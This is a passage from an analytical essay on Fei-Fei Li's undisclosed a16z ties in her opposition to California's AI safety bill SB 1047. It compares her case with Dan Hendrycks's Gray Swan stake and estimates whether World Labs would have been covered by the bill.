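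Li's company was linked to the campaign against SB 1047 partly through Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z. The firm's notes for a June 2025 podcast with Li describe him as an early investor in World Labs. He was also a "particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists who opposed the bill, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" Casado said at a *Fortune* event in December 2024. He thought he should have a voice in the debate but should not drive it, as he had done over SB 1047, and he hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. Li was both an academic and the founder of a company he had funded, so handing the debate to academics would not necessarily remove investors' interests from it.

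### How politicians used the op-ed

The omission mattered more because opponents of the bill presented Li as an independent scholar. Three days after her op-ed appeared, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's newsletter, summarized it at length and described her as a renowned computer scientist, Stanford professor and co-director of the university's AI institute. The Chamber led a business coalition against the bill, so a professor's support was more useful to it than another executive's.

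Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, relied on Li most openly. In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, issued on August 16, 2024, she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." She then referred readers to "Stanford scholar Fei-Fei Li," who she said was "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher." Pelosi was recommending Li as a guide to a better policy, not just citing one of her arguments.

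Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had written to Newsom the day before, asking him to veto the bill. Roll Call (2024) quoted them as calling it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do," an argument close to Li's. According to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, their letter cited her op-ed prominently, and neither they nor Pelosi mentioned her a16z backing. Lovely added that an a16z partner was the first to publish the letter.

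The members also had reasons of their own, and for at least Lofgren and Eshoo, Li was probably an authority to cite rather than the source of their opposition. Lofgren sent Wiener her objections on August 7, the day after the op-ed, in a letter with footnotes to research and government reports. She could hardly have written it overnight in response to Li. In an August 19 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited their views to work on federal AI law, fifteen congressional hearings since 2019 and the Science Committee's expert staff, and did not mention Li. They argued that the tests and standards the bill depended on were too immature, and that developers in other states could still release dangerous models on the internet.

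Newsom gave her a more lasting role by naming her among the leaders of the expert group he announced with his veto. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, noted that she had been a vocal opponent and that World Labs had raised $230 million. Her company was therefore public knowledge by then, and Newsom could have considered it, but it is not known whether he did.

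### Replies to the charge

Li does not appear to have answered the criticism in public. The simplest of several possible replies is that her backing was not a secret. The *Financial Times* had reported a16z's investment in July 2024, and anyone who searched for her name could have found the report.

That is a good answer to any suggestion that she hid the company but a weak one to the complaint about disclosure, because an author's note exists so that readers do not have to investigate the author. Li was running a startup valued at more than $1 billion when she named "little tech" among the groups the bill would hurt. Without a sentence disclosing this, readers could reasonably have taken her for an outside observer of that sector.

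It is unclear who was at fault. Editors often write such notes from what a contributor gives them, and there is no record of whether Li told *Fortune* about World Labs or whether *Fortune* asked. The magazine was also slow to mention the company in its own reporting. On August 26, more than a month after the *Financial Times* report, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) described Li as a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher.

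Li's defenders can also point out that she opposed the bill before she wrote the op-ed. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), published in *Fortune* on July 15, listed "Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li" among the bill's critics. But World Labs had already raised two rounds of funding by that month, so the article does not show that she opposed the bill before a16z invested.

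A stronger reply is that people without her ties made similar arguments. CalChamber reported that faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses had signed a statement against the bill, as had postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. They warned that SB 1047 would harm research by discouraging companies from releasing open models, and that methods for forecasting AI risks were unscientific. Li also made the first argument. The Chamber did not name the signers, so readers cannot check from its summary whether any of them had a company or an investor, though few graduate students have venture-backed startups.

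Academics were divided, however. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in an August 7 letter to California's leaders, calling it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). An academic with no financial interest could therefore have supported or opposed the bill, so Li's opposition alone is not evidence of her motives.

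### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, a prominent supporter of SB 1047, faced the same charge a few weeks before Li's op-ed. He directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and he had testified for the bill before a legislative committee on July 2. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the security of AI models. Critics connected the company with the bill's requirement for outside audits.

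Brandon Gorrell, in the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024), argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he was helping to create. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the audits in the bill. He said these audits would check whether a company had done what it claimed, much as an accounting firm does, not whether its testing was good enough. Gorrell answered that auditors would need test results to check, and that developers could use Gray Swan's software to produce them.

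On July 25 the company announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an adviser without pay or equity. In the same statement, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and told TIME that he held no equity there and took a salary of $1 a year. Astral Codex Ten first credited him with giving away about $20 million in equity, then corrected the claim. His Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that he said he had turned down.

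Li compares unfavorably with Hendrycks on disclosure. After critics found his stake in Gray Swan, he argued with them for a few days and then gave it up, though he denied that it was a real conflict. Li could not easily have done the same. Hendrycks was an adviser with a full-time job elsewhere, while she was chief executive of World Labs and its best-known founder. Giving up her shares would have meant giving up much of the reason to build the company. The fair equivalent for her was to tell readers about her stake.

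Divestment also removes only a financial conflict of interest. The Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder closely tied to effective altruism, according to Gorrell, and the bill's success would have increased the center's influence. Goldman's *Fortune* article mentioned that funder and Hendrycks's work for xAI, but introduced Li only as a professor. The omission may have been innocent, since the *Financial Times* published its report on World Labs at about the same time.

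### Would the bill have covered World Labs?

Li had a possible direct stake in SB 1047 because the bill might have regulated her own company. She also had a possible indirect stake through a16z, which had many other AI investments to protect.

To be covered by the bill, World Labs would have had to train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second when running at 40 percent of its theoretical peak. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $139 million. Rental prices varied considerably, so the table also gives the cost at $3 an hour.

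| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of $230 million | Cost at $3 an hour | Share of $230 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 10^26 operations | 69 million | $139 million | 60% | $208 million | 91% |
| Fine-tuning a covered model, 3 × 10^25 operations | 21 million | $42 million | 18% | $63 million | 27% |

World Labs's direct stake in the bill was therefore small in August 2024. It could have paid for a covered model that year only by spending most of its money on a single training run, and it also had to pay its staff, collect data and train smaller experimental models first. Fine-tuning was more affordable, but it counted only if the company started from somebody else's covered model, and none existed yet.

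After World Labs raised another $1 billion in early 2026, though, the same $139 million run would have used about 14 percent of the new money. a16z maintained that the bill already reached startups. In its letter to Wiener of August 2, 2024, a16z (2024) wrote that training costs at early-stage AI companies "routinely exceed" $100 million, and that several companies it funded had raised well over that sum to pay for training. But the bill counted only the cost of training a single model, not the total raised for training. A founder who believed her investor on this point would have thought her company more exposed to the bill than it was.

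The stake through a16z was larger but less direct. The firm told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development companies, including open-source developers. If SB 1047 had reduced the value of those companies, a16z would have lost money, but the value of Li's shares in World Labs might not have changed. Her interest was in her relationship with the firm. A startup that expects to raise more money has a reason to stay on good terms with a lead investor, and publicly supporting a bill that a16z was fighting would have put that at risk. Staying silent would have risked much less, however, and there is no evidence that a16z asked her to speak. The relationship was still a conflict of interest, and would have been even if World Labs had never trained a large model.

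### Did the backing shape her view?

Lovely's word "parroted" implies that Li took her arguments from a16z. This can be tested against the letter that the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent to Wiener four days before her op-ed appeared. Ramaswamy and Li both warned about the burden on small developers, attacked the "kill switch," and said the bill would harm open-source AI. The overlap is substantial and includes the claims her critics blamed her for most.

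In the rest of the letter, Ramaswamy argued that the bill violated the Constitution by interfering with interstate commerce, that its perjury provision would expose founders to criminal charges, that it would drive companies out of California, and that Chinese companies were catching up. Li used none of these arguments. She wrote about students, public investment, bias and deepfakes, which he did not treat as reasons to oppose the bill. Lofgren independently made the complaint about deepfakes and discrimination.

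Li also left out a16z's best point on the shutdown rule. Ramaswamy had noticed the unqualified phrase "a covered model" in the July text, which was the strongest support for Li's claim about open models. If she had been working from the firm's letter, she would have had good reason to use it. The omission is only modest evidence that she wrote independently, because an op-ed has little room for statutory detail.

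Her work for Stanford HAI and the federal task force shows that her concern for academic research also predates World Labs, so her call for public investment is easy to explain without a16z. Her views on open-source liability are harder to trace. a16z may also have chosen to fund her because its partners already shared her outlook. Messages between Li and Casado from that summer could help settle this, but none are public.

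Li's actions after the veto give some further evidence. By December 2024 she had signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a proposal co-written by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. According to Brice, it called for more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, and for better ways to monitor harms after release. In February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, Li said policy should be based on science, not "science fiction." Supporters of SB 1047 could easily take this as dismissing the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent, but it could also mean only that governments should ask for evidence.

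The expert group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, fits the second reading better. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outside experts evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They also accepted that policymakers should prepare for some dangers not yet observed. Their position differed from a16z's, particularly on outside evaluation. In a letter the previous August, a16z had objected that auditors had no standard criteria to apply and that audits would burden startups and expose confidential information. The difference is limited, though, because a16z was opposing a legal mandate and the group did not endorse any particular bill.

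Wiener drew on the group's work for SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. In a California State Senate press release, he described it as making leading companies' voluntary safety practices legally binding. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no requirement for full shutdown or outside audits. Li had asked in her op-ed to work with Wiener on a better bill, and she contributed to one through the group. That makes it harder to portray her as opposing all regulation on a16z's behalf. It is weaker evidence about her position in August 2024, because she contributed later, as one of three leaders writing for a governor who had already rejected the stricter bill.
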